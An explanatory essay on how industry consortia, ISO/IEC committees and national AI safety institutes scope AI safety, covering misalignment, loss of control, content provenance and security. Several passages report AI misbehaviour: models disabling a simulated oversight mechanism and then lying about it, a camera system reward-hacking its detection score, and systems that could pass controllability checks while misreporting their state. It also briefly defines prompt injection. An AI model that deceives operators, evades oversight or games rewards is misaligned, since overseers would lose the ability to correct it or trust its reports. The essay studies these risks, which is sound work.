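# How industry consortia, standards bodies and national institutes define AI safety, and what they leave out

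## The bodies and how to read their scope

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Companies, standards committees and governments have all founded bodies whose stated purpose is AI safety, AI security or trustworthy AI, but each defines its scope differently. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the government institutes back to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where governments signed a declaration on the most capable AI models. The signatories worried about deliberate misuse and about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Few bodies have taken on all of these problems.

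A body's scope matters because its staff write tests for what falls within it. A persistent worry is that security and content authenticity (showing where a text, image or recording came from and whether AI made it) have drawn effort away from the problem of AI systems that pursue unintended goals or that nobody can stop. The evidence is in charters, evaluation guides, work plans and budgets, which are easy to misread.

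### Who founds them, who pays, who votes

Companies set up, fund and run industry consortia. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, is an American non-profit founded in 2023. Member firms fund it through fees and their representatives sit on its board, according to the forum's *Our mission*. The forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which rules out nearly every university and consumer group.

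The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a little more open. OASIS Open (2024), the standards organisation that hosts it, named Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as its founding premier sponsors. Coalition for Secure AI's *Mission and Scope* gives each sponsoring organisation one vote on the governing board and the technical steering committee one vote as well. Academics, non-profits and government bodies can hold appointed seats on the technical committee, which advises the board. Anyone may contribute text or code. Consortia of this kind publish papers, checklists and software tools for voluntary use.

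The main international standards committee for AI is SC 42, a subcommittee created in 2017 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. Its voting members are national standards bodies. The *Help & FAQ* of another ISO committee, ISO/TC 154, describes some of these bodies as wholly private and others as part of their governments. According to ISO, outside organisations such as Consumers International and the Partnership on AI can read SC 42's documents as liaisons.

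Under ISO's procedure, a new project needs approval from a simple majority of the committee's participating members, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts. A working group then drafts the text, and its experts act independently of their countries. The near-final draft needs two-thirds of the participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against, and the final text must meet the same thresholds.

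National members' dues and sales of standards support ISO's secretariat in Geneva, but ISO estimates that this office accounts for only about a fifth of the cost of standards work. The organisations that manage projects or lend experts pay the rest. In practice, a subject moves forward when an employer will pay a specialist to sit in the working group, and that payment doesn't appear in any committee's budget.

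ISO's *Membership manual* describes ISO standards as voluntary, though governments draw on them when they write regulations. European law gives its own harmonised standards more weight. Once the EU cites one, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

The third kind of body is the national institute, which a government sets up and funds. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues describe all three as technical government bodies with a mandate for advanced AI and no regulatory powers. As of October 2024, they listed Britain's funding as £100 million until 2030, the United States' as $10 million for 2024/2025, and Japan's as "unclear".

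Officials make the decisions at national institutes, without a vote of members, and sometimes many officials are involved. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), where a council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy and a steering committee under the institute's director assesses projects. An evaluation guide from such an institute is advisory, though it carries some weight with companies that sell to the government. The EU's AI Office is the exception, since it does similar evaluation work and also regulates.

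### Misalignment, loss of control and their neighbours

Two concerns need more explanation than the others, because everyday language has no good word for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. In one of its examples, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one its makers intended, even though the software had no bug in the ordinary sense and no attacker was involved.

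The same work defines loss of control as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. There are no full examples of this, only partial ones from laboratory experiments. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.

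Bengio and colleagues argue that an actual loss of control would require three things at once: a system capable of defeating human countermeasures, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Based on evidence from before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capability.

Misalignment and loss of control can occur separately. The coin-seeking agent was misaligned, but anyone could have switched it off. A person could also deliberately instruct a capable system to escape control, and the system would then be doing what that person wanted.

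Definitions of loss of control also differ enough to change how many cases are counted. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, stay close to Bengio and colleagues and define it as a hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. They contrast this with a US Senate bill of September 2025 which, in their summary, treats a system that pursues goals other than its designers' as already a "loss-of-control scenario". Read literally, the bill would cover the agent and its coin. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to a literature that often leaves "control" undefined, and proposes defining it as "the ability to set and get goals". Under that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. A charter that mentions loss of control without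 defining it could mean any of these.

The other risk classes are more familiar:

- Misuse is a person employing a working system to do harm, for instance to run a scam or to get help with a biological weapon.
- An accident is a failure nobody intended, such as a legal brief that cites a precedent the AI invented.
- In an attack on an AI system, the system is the victim. Someone steals the model, poisons its training data or hides instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read, a trick known as prompt injection.
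- Bias is unfair treatment of some groups, often learned from skewed data.
- False content covers deepfakes and fabricated news, and some bodies add the errors a model makes on its own.

The categories overlap. An agent hijacked by a prompt injection acts against its user's wishes, which looks like misalignment, but the cause is an attacker and the remedy is a security one. Bengio and colleagues list loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside ordinary unreliability, so a body that claims to cover malfunctions may or may not mean to include loss of control. "Security" also has more than one meaning. Their glossary defines it as a system's resilience to technical interference, while some bodies extend it to protecting the public from people who misuse AI.

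Partial coverage is normal, even in research. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which sorts the literature into seven risk domains, found that the average document dealt with 67% of them. A body that covers four or five classes out of seven is therefore unremarkable, and which classes it omits is more informative than how many it covers.

### Words that do not survive translation

English distinguishes safety from security, so people speak of aviation safety when they fear a faulty aircraft and airport security when they fear a bomber. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), written by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy in response to Britain renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, notes that few languages make this distinction. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both.

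Translators therefore have to choose between "safety" and "security", and they choose differently. CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, an English version of a draft Chinese standard from a Georgetown University research centre, uses "safety" in most places, although the translator notes that the draft's own English title uses "security". By CSET's count, the later version of the standard names more than thirty risks, ranging from algorithmic bias and copyright infringement to how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper makes the opposite choice and uses "security" in the title, yet the discussion of *anquan* opens with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and goes on to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, none of them known for work on network security.

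Because *anquan* is ambiguous, its use alone can't settle a current disagreement over what it covers. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the term has begun to include international concerns such as existential risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about that reading and treats a December 2024 pledge on *anquan* by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese firms as a case of imagined convergence.

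Japanese raises a different problem. Official texts often pair *anzen*, safety, with *anshin*, which is closer to the public's peace of mind. The usual English translation of the pair is "safe and secure". When the Japan AI Safety Institute describes its role in English as promoting "the safe and secure use of AI", a reader may think of defences against hackers where a Japanese official meant public reassurance. The institute also has a Security Team, so both senses are relevant. A workable rule for either language is to judge scope by the risks listed after the noun rather than by the noun.

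### Five steps from silence to money

A body can mention a concern and do nothing about it. To keep mention and action apart, it helps to place each concern on a five-step scale. Take an invented charter clause:

*The Alliance promotes AI that is secure, fair and under human control. It will publish a test for prompt injection by June. A working group of two engineers, paid from members' fees, will maintain the test.*

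| Step | Evidence needed | What reaches this step in the invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No mention | Misalignment, false content |
| Named | A word or phrase | Bias ("fair"), loss of control ("under human control") |
| Given a definition or test | Wording or a procedure precise enough to tell a pass from a failure | Attacks on AI systems |
| Assigned | A team or project with the task | Attacks on AI systems |
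| Funded | Money or paid staff for that task | Attacks on AI systems |

The first sentence of the clause gives three concerns equal prominence, but only one has a test, and it is the only one anyone is working on. The Alliance could still truthfully say that human control is among its founding aims.

Real bodies can skip steps. A government may pay for research on a risk that nobody has yet defined, in which case the record should show funding without a definition. Standards committees have the reverse problem, a definition without visible funding, because employers pay the experts. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a simpler scale, grading governance documents as having no, minimal or good coverage of each risk. That suits a large collection of texts, but it measures only how well a document treats a subject, and a document can treat a subject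 well when no staff are assigned to it.

The bottom of the scale needs the most care, because a body may leave a topic unmentioned for several reasons, one of which is a division of labour. The Coalition for Secure AI's *CoSAI Charter* (2024) has an unusually frank scope clause that includes prompt injection and model theft but excludes misinformation, hallucinations, bias and content safety generally. The charter also commits the coalition to avoiding overlap with the Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership on AI and others. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy and copyright from their 2026 edition, partly to complement a United Nations panel with a broader remit.

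If a body is said to omit a subject because another body covers it, readers can check whether the other body does. The CoSAI charter does not mention misalignment, and it is not clear whether the Frontier Model Forum covers it. The Forum lists workstreams on biology, cyber, nuclear matters, AI security and "Frontier Frameworks". The last could include misaligned systems, since companies use such frameworks to plan for risks from more capable models, but the title does not show whether it does.

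Some documents don't mention safety because they weren't written to define it. SC 42's official scope is "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence", plus a line about guiding other committees. It mentions no risks because its purpose is to establish which ISO committee is responsible for AI. Treating these omissions as neglect would mean concluding that SC 42 neglects every risk. The committee's work programme is the place to check which risks it addresses.

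A body may also leave something out through neglect, which critics are quick to see. The Center for AI Policy charged that the British institute's new focus on harms with a clear perpetrator left out systems that fail without anyone intending harm. Checking whether that was true of the institute's work, and not just its announcement, would require looking at its projects and spending.

A body may also leave out a concern because it finds the evidence weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found weak plausibility for most components of loss of control and warned that overestimating the risk could divert regulators from more measurable harms. It also acknowledges that weak findings in current systems do not refute the theoretical argument, since the dangerous dynamics may appear only in more capable systems. South Korea's institute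 has loss of control in its mandate, while the American institute concentrates on weapons and cyber risks. The scale records that difference but does not show which government judged the danger correctly. It also does not show crowding out, which would require evidence that money or people went to one concern instead of another.

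## 2016 to 2022: trustworthiness and content provenance

Companies and standards committees settled most of their vocabulary before any government had a safety institute. They usually wrote "trustworthy", and by "safety" they mostly meant what an engineer means when certifying a lift or a railway signal. Researchers were already using "safety" in another sense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, several of them at Google and OpenAI, described how a learning system can do harm with no attacker involved, because its designers gave it the wrong objective or trained it on too narrow a set of situations. One such failure was "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the intended task. Some of this research reached the consortia and committees, slowly and in an altered form. A different set of companies worked on the problem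 of fake images, and they moved faster.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. Apple joined soon afterwards, and Partnership on AI's *About Us* counts it as a sixth founder. Companies pay the Partnership membership dues and foundations give it grants. Six people from non-profit organisations joined its board in 2017, so it had a broader base than the Frontier Model Forum would have later.

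When the research institute Data & Society joined the Partnership in May 2017, it listed the Partnership's seven "thematic pillars" (Data & Society, 2017). The first was safety-critical AI. The others were fair, transparent and accountable AI; collaboration between people and AI systems; labour and the economy; social influences; social good; and "special initiatives".

The Partnership on AI's safety pillar was narrower than its position suggests. The Partnership described it in terms of fields such as healthcare and transport, where AI tools might replace or supplement human decisions, and promised studies and good practice for using AI there. It also said these tools must be "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people they affect, and listed "containment" of the technology among its goals without explaining it. Misalignment and loss of control therefore both rate "named" on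 the five-step scale.

Partnership on AI's working group on safety-critical AI first met in 2018, at Microsoft in San Francisco. According to *“Safety-Critical AI” Working Group launches in San Francisco*, its co-chairs were Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft. The group's charter, *Safety-Critical AI* (2021), separates an urgent question, how to make systems behave safely in uncertain or hostile surroundings, from a longer-term one about the foundations that more capable systems would need. The planned topics leaned towards the urgent question. They included attacks on deployed machine-learning systems, "computer security and AI", measuring safety and predictability, data sharing, and human factors. None dealt specifically with systems that pursue unintended goals, although the list was open-ended.

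The Partnership's later work went further than its charter suggests. In 2019 Wainwright and Eckersley, both by then employed by the Partnership, released SafeLife, a set of simulated game levels for learning agents. An agent earns points for building certain patterns, and a separate score measures how much it unnecessarily damages others. SafeLife therefore tests for unwanted side effects, which are one kind of misalignment. It was a small effort in an organisation that also worked on hiring, criminal justice and manipulated media, but it reached the top of the scale.

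### What SC 42 means by trustworthiness

SC 42, the international standards committee for AI, published its overview of trustworthiness in May 2020 as a technical report, TR 24028. India's national standards body, the Bureau of Indian Standards, later adopted the text unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A note gives twelve characteristics as examples: reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability. The note omits fairness and controllability, which the committee discusses elsewhere in the text.

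The definition would cover a misaligned system, since a system with the wrong goal fails to meet expectations, but it would also cover a slow website for the same reason. According to the note, the characteristics that apply depend on the sector, product and technology, so whoever applies the definition has to choose them. SC 42 also excluded levels of trustworthiness from the document's scope. TR 24028 is a technical report, which contains information but no requirements, so companies have nothing to comply with. SC 42's parent committee also applied the idea beyond AI, issuing a nine-page definition of trustworthiness for systems and services in general in July 2022, according to ISO.

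SC 42 took its definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", from a guide to writing safety standards. Harm means injury, or damage to health, property or the environment, though the committee later adds harm to social and cultural environments. Applying this definition means listing the hazards of a product in its intended use and foreseeable misuse, then reducing each risk to a tolerable level. A more autonomous product is not necessarily more dangerous. A self-driving car and a robot vacuum cleaner may both steer themselves, but the car is far more likely to kill somebody.

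The passage that comes closest to describing misalignment is about specifications, the written descriptions of what a product should do. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the committee traces most product failures to the specification phase. Somebody writes down an idea and a developer interprets it, which introduces a mismatch. Machine learning introduces more, because the final algorithm follows concepts that training extracted from data. The coin-seeking agent in the previous section is an example. SC 42 recommends writing requirements that somebody can verify. It concedes elsewhere that verification is hard for AI, because testers often can't tell whether an output was correct. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

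SC 42's foundational text covers attacks on AI systems more fully, with separate passages on poisoned training data, inputs altered to fool a model, and model theft. It has very little on content authenticity, and gives deepfakes less space than the unintended behaviour of machines. It has no separate definition of "authenticity", and one short paragraph covers machines that imitate handwriting, voices and conversation, with fake members of a dating service as the example.

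### Controllability and functional safety

ISO and IEC respond to proposals from their members rather than choosing their own subjects, as Fort (2024) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. Controllability began as one of these proposals and went through the voting procedure described earlier. TR 24028 had described it as a means for an operator to take over from an AI system but had not defined the word. The British standards body put a proposal for a fuller document out for public comment, and SC 42's trustworthiness working group drafted the document. The timeline from AI Standards Hub (2024) runs from August 2021 to publication on 10 April 2024, and ChatGPT appeared about halfway through that period.

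The result is a technical specification, a document ISO uses when a subject isn't ready for a full international standard. The specification costs 159 Swiss francs. Fort lists such prices, the slow pace and a revision cycle of typically five years among the limits of the ISO/IEC process for AI safety.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) defines a system as controllable if it shows its internal state or observable behaviour to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. The controller can be an authorised human or another external agent, including software. TS 8200 recommends that designers divide the system's operation into distinct states that qualified people can observe, for instance through logs, and work out which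 of them are safe. A safe state neither has nor leads to "unwanted consequences or loss of control", and uncertain states count as unsafe.

The document also defines an "out of control state", in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". It lists communication interruption, "system defection", resource limitation and security as possible reasons. "Defection" is probably a slip for "defect", given the other reasons listed.

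A delivery robot that loses its radio link and a server too overloaded to process a stop command both fit the definition well. A software agent that copies itself to another machine instead of obeying a stop command is a harder case, because it is able to receive and execute the command. The condition about showing its state has a similar weakness, since it works only if the displayed state is accurate. A system that makes false statements about its own actions, as some models did in the experiments Bengio and colleagues describe, could meet both conditions when tested.

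TS 8200 covers loss of control and includes clauses on functional testing, so the concern counts as "given a definition or test" rather than only "named". The test covers whether an operator has a working means of intervention, but not whether a capable system would try to defeat it. A working stop button is still worth specifying, and many products lack one.

SC 42's other relevant document, TR 5469, comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with protective functions such as the sensor that halts a press when a hand enters it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The document finally uses the research vocabulary of 2016, including in a passage on reward hacking. Its example is a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people and learns to follow them with its sensors, so it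 scores very well but misses critical events elsewhere. One remedy is an independent system that checks the reward claims, and another is to train the reward function separately, based only on the desired outcome. The next passage covers safe exploration, the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error when some of the errors are dangerous.

The document describes misalignment, with worked remedies, for people who build machinery. It also acknowledges the limits of the method. Functional safety needs a detailed specification and a well-understood environment, but AI development often starts with vague goals in complicated surroundings. The document calls the result "a new type of uncertainty beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments". A general-purpose chatbot or coding agent fits the method far less well than a press with a hand sensor, because it can meet almost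 any situation.

TR 5469 also sets no requirements. Its multi-part successor, TS 22440, is meant to cover methods and architectures in more depth. According to BSI, the British standards body, it includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. Voting closed in April 2026 on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples.

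SC 42 had published more than two dozen documents by the end of 2024, most of them on terminology, data, bias, robustness, software quality and risk management. Companies advertise ISO/IEC 42001 most. Published in 2023, it sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. An auditor can certify a company against it, but the certificate covers the company's procedures and does not rate any model. European standards committees need requirements that support a law on products, so they have had to write several documents of their own.

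### Japan: safety as a kind of quality

Japan's government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019. They rest on three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The seven principles cover human-centricity, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and fairness with accountability and transparency. None is titled "safety". The document discusses safety under security, for which the Japanese text uses the English loanword *sekyuriti*. It says that automation will make many social systems safer, but that AI cannot be relied on to respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks. It calls for research on evaluating and reducing such risks, and warns society against depending on one AI system or a few.

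Five years before the Japan AI Safety Institute existed, Japan's AI principles put failures in unfamiliar conditions and failures caused by attacks under the same heading. They had no separate entry for systems that pursue unintended goals or resist control.

An engineer can't do much with principles at that level. The more practical work came from the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute. AIST began a project on AI quality in 2018 and published the first edition of its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guidelines* in 2020 and the fourth in 2024. Its approach spread well beyond Japan through the testbed it built, its contributions to TR 5469, and its leading role in coordinating Japan's domestic committees for SC 42.

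The guidelines divide quality into three layers, which can be illustrated by a camera that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close. *Quality in use* means that nobody gets hurt and the line doesn't halt every few minutes. *External quality* is what the camera's software must achieve to make that possible, such as a very low rate of missed workers. In the first edition, AIST sorted external quality into avoiding harm, performance and fairness, and the required level of safety rises with the severity of the possible accident. *Internal quality* is what the developers can check directly: whether they analysed the requirements fully, whether the training data covers workers who are crouching or in dark clothing, and whether the trained model is stable when the lighting changes. The guidelines therefore treat safety as one quality among several and give the quality department a list of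 things to inspect.

AIST's check on data coverage would probably have caught the coin-seeking agent, since a careful inspector would have asked for training levels with the coin in other places. But the check depends on listing the relevant situations in advance, which is feasible for a robot arm in a known factory and much less so for a general-purpose model whose users invent new tasks every day. Data coverage also gives no protection against a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

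AIST recruits for the industry consortium it set up in December 2024 by telling prospective members that they will no longer have to worry about how far their quality evaluation should go. Such a limit appeals to companies, but nobody can yet offer one for misalignment.

### A news photograph from camera to reader

Work on content provenance, the recorded origin and editing history of a piece of content, began largely outside the standards committees. In November 2019 Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative with the *New York Times* and Twitter. The initiative recruits companies and distributes free tools. A separate body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), writes the technical rules. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021, and it published version 1.0 of its specification in January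 2022.

The specification describes a signed record, called a manifest, that accompanies a file. Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street.

1. **The camera.** The camera runs the image data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one pixel gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The camera puts this hash into a record with the time, the camera model and, if the photographer agrees, the location. It signs the record with a private key stored inside it. A digital certificate links the matching public key to the manufacturer.
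2. **The picture desk.** An editor crops the photograph and brightens it. The file has now changed, so the camera's hash no longer fits. The editing software writes a new record containing the new hash, a list of the two edits and a copy of the camera's record, and signs it with its own key.
3. **Publication.** The newspaper's website shrinks the picture and writes one more record, which it signs with a certificate issued to the *Gazette*.
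4. **The reader.** Software in the reader's browser calculates the hash again, checks the signature, and looks up whether the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts and is still valid. The reader sees the newspaper's name, the edits and the camera.

Let *x* be the picture the *Gazette* published, *H* the hash function, and *c* the record that contains *H(x)*. The newspaper signs *c* with its private key, producing a signature *s*. A reader who receives a file *y* checks that *H(y)* equals the hash in *c*, and that *s* is a valid signature on *c* under the newspaper's public key. If both checks succeed, *y* is almost certainly identical to *x*, and whoever holds the *Gazette*'s key signed *c*, but neither check tests whether the picture is accurate about the flood.

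The edit history is weaker evidence than the hash. The reader doesn't have the uncropped original, so the browser can't recalculate the camera's hash. If the history lists only cropping and brightening, the reader has to trust that the editing software recorded every change.

| What somebody does | What the reader's software finds |
|---|---|
| Paints the water higher and leaves the record in place | Failed check: the file changed after signing |
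| Takes a screenshot, or uploads the picture to a site that strips the record | No record |
| Removes the record and signs a new one | An intact signature, but under a different name or from an unknown issuer |
| Points a signing camera at an AI-made flood on a screen | A valid record from a real camera |
| Publishes a genuine picture of an old flood as today's news | A valid record, whose date may expose the trick |

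A valid signature also does not show whether the signer's equipment worked properly. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign an image it had not taken.

The most common failure is stripping, the loss of the attached record, which takes no skill. Many websites discard attached data when they compress an upload. The photograph then looks like any other unsigned picture, and the software gives no warning because most genuine pictures never had a record. As a partial remedy, the specification lets a publisher hide a watermark in the image or store a fingerprint, a compact description of how the picture looks that still matches after the picture is resized. Software can use either one to find the lost record in a database. This works only if the publisher registered the picture and somebody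 runs the search, and a fingerprint match, unlike a hash match, is only approximate.

The same record can label AI images if the generator adds a signed statement that it made the picture. Companies have turned to this method, among others, to prepare for the EU's labelling rules. Somebody who wants to deceive will choose a generator that leaves the statement out, so provenance is much less useful for exposing dishonest publishers than for helping honest ones prove what is theirs.

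Japan's Originator Profile identifies who is behind a web page. Newspapers, broadcasters and advertising companies set up the group that runs it around the end of 2022, with the internet pioneer Jun Murai of Keio University as chair. A third party confirms the identity of a publisher or advertiser and signs a profile with its name, contact details and similar information. The publisher or advertiser then signs its articles or advertisements. When a reader opens a page, the browser checks both signatures and displays the profile. A copied *Gazette* article on a fraudulent site would lack a valid profile for that site. Originator Profile has no camera record or list of edits, so it complements C2PA, which follows a file through its changes, but neither system judges whether an article is true.

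### Why companies agreed on this problem early

Adobe could build provenance into Photoshop, and camera makers could build it into cameras. The specification defines which data to hash and how to format the result, so two companies' programs should reach the same verdict on the same file. Companies could adopt it without settling what counts as true or holding back a product. Publishers protected their reputations, and software firms gained a feature to sell. Fujitsu's later consortium, Frontria, also treated disinformation as a problem companies could work on together.

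Companies had much less to build on for misalignment. Tests such as SafeLife existed by 2019, but they measured small agents in simple games, and customers for photo editors or industrial robots were not asking for the results. For more general systems, the oracle problem made it hard to agree on a pass mark. The US standards agency NIST made a similar distinction in a 2024 plan summarised by Fort. It listed ways of showing the origins of digital content among the subjects that were urgent and ready for standards, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, among those that needed more basic science first.

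That difference in readiness explains most of provenance's head start, so there is no need to assume that provenance work drew effort away from other safety problems. The engineers who wrote the C2PA specification came from imaging, chip-making and broadcasting, and probably few of them would otherwise have worked on reward hacking in 2021.

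## 2023 to 2025: the British and American institutes

Governments took up AI safety in November 2023 and gave prominence to loss of control, the concern that companies and standards committees had covered least. The British organisers of the Bletchley Park summit chose misuse and loss of control as its two topics. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* explains that other bodies, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, were already working on other risks and harms.

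Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, attended, along with the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) kept the organisers' division. It lists many matters that need to be addressed, from human rights and fairness to privacy and bias, followed by a single sentence on AI's capacity to produce deceptive content. A separate passage covers the most capable general-purpose models, with misuse and loss of control as the main risks. The governments attached their plans for shared research, safety testing and national policies to this passage, which gave loss of control the beginnings of a work programme. Deceptive content rates "named" on the five-step scale.

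### Britain's founding remit

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on the last day of the summit. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced in April 2023, as Araujo and colleagues recount, and its remit was wider than the summit's agenda. Staff would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), sets out four areas for early tests:

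- Dual-use capabilities, meaning how far a model could help someone with cybercrime, biological or chemical weapons, or large-scale disinformation.
- Societal impacts, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, biased outputs, discrimination, and damage to democracy and public trust.
- System safety and security, or how well the safeguards around a model stand up to people who attack them.
- Loss of control, including whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

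The paper describes loss of control as the point where human overseers can no longer constrain a system effectively. It also lists abilities to test for, so loss of control started at "given a definition or test". The British plan went further than the ISO/IEC specification on controllability, published five months later. It covered the harder part of the problem, which is whether the system might deceive the operator or adapt to the intervention.

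Content authenticity received less attention. The government mentioned disinformation as a form of misuse and warned that realistic false content could reduce public trust, but it left provenance records and watermarks out of the test areas. It explicitly included security from the beginning, writing in the paper, "Both AI safety and security are in scope."

The institute would not certify any system as safe, and it was not responsible for release decisions. The government described the institute's tests as a possible early warning system.

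The institute did much less on social harms than its remit suggests. In May 2024 UK AISI described its first published tests of leading models, which covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the ability to act as an agent, and the strength of safeguards. That August it announced work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting), focusing on loss of control and autonomy. It also studied whether people want AI to be more human-like, and offered grants for research on wider social effects. None of its blog posts from this period has "bias" in its title, which is crude evidence that bias was never a large part of its work.

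### The American institute and its consortium

At Bletchley, the United States announced its own institute and placed it in NIST. An executive order from President Biden had just given the agency several tasks. According to NIST (2023), these included guidance on evaluating AI systems, test environments, and guidance on authenticating human-created content and watermarking AI-generated content. The American institute therefore had content authenticity as an official task from its first week, while the British institute had no such task.

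Content authentication kept its place in the plans as they became more detailed. *US AI Safety Institute Consortium*, a set of slides by the NIST adviser Jake Taylor for the founding workshop, listed it among the institute's research activities, next to fundamental research on the science of AI safety. *AI Innovation Lab*, which NIST's chief AI adviser, Elham Tabassi (2024), presented to the agency's outside advisers in June 2024, listed twelve deliverables due under the executive order. Three concerned the authentication of synthetic content (text, images or sound generated by AI). Others dealt with red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), privacy, secure software and suppliers of synthetic DNA, but none of the twelve explicitly dealt with loss of control.

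Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, presented her own plan at the same meeting. Her staff would test frontier models directly, starting with capabilities that could threaten national security. They would write guidance on testing, safety and security measures, and detecting synthetic content. They would also do basic research in areas such as interpretability, which might one day help identify a misaligned model. Loss of control wasn't in this plan either. The plan already had the focus on national security that many people later attributed to the Trump administration.

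A consortium supported the institute. NIST recruited companies, universities, non-profits, and state and local governments, which signed a research agreement and contributed expertise, data, models or facilities. It had more than 280 members by June 2024. Tabassi listed five working groups:

- Risk Management for Generative AI
- Synthetic Content
- Capability Evaluations
- Red-Teaming
- Safety & Security

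Only the Synthetic Content group focused mainly on authenticity. No group was dedicated to loss of control. Members could have studied it under capability evaluations, but that group's title did not require it.

The consortium's members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* highlights three pieces of work presented there. The first was a template for organisations to report voluntarily on how they manage the risks of generative AI. The other two were research on how to evaluate a model's usefulness to someone planning a chemical or biological attack, and work on safeguards against misuse. All three fit the American plan, which emphasises deliberate harm.

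NIST's main document on authenticity, AI 100-4, had come out a few weeks earlier. It surveys methods for tracking where content came from, labelling AI output with watermarks and other marks, and detecting AI output that has no label. It also covers ways to stop generators from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent. Provenance methods don't solve that problem, because an abusive image still harms the victim when it is labelled and its origin is recorded. By covering both problems in one document, NIST made synthetic content a broader category than the one C2PA's engineers had worked on. The institute then asked outside researchers for proposals on reducing these risks, and NIST described the aim as improving AI safety, so the American definition of safety included work on deepfakes.

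### The international network and its joint tests

The Commerce Department announced plans for a global network of institutes in May 2024, when the American institute published its strategy. The network began that November at a meeting in the San Francisco area, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

The network's first meeting covered the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models (large models that other products build on), and risk assessment for advanced systems. The hosts gave synthetic content a good deal of attention. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, they released AI 100-4 on the day of the launch as part of the network's research effort. Several governments and funders also pledged money for research on synthetic content.

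Australia and Canada led a research agenda on synthetic content. The Australian Government's *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* sets three priorities: safeguards inside AI models, techniques that show when content is AI-generated, and the effects of such content as it spreads online. The agenda gave the network a definition of the problem and two members responsible for it, but at its founding the network had no comparable arrangement for loss of control.

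The American government set up a separate domestic group for the more sensitive work. MeriTalk's *State, Commerce Launch International Network on AI Safety* describes a group whose members would develop evaluation methods and carry out joint national security assessments and red-teaming. A government is unlikely to share the details of a test for weapons knowledge with nine other members, so the international network's public work was bound to lean towards less sensitive subjects.

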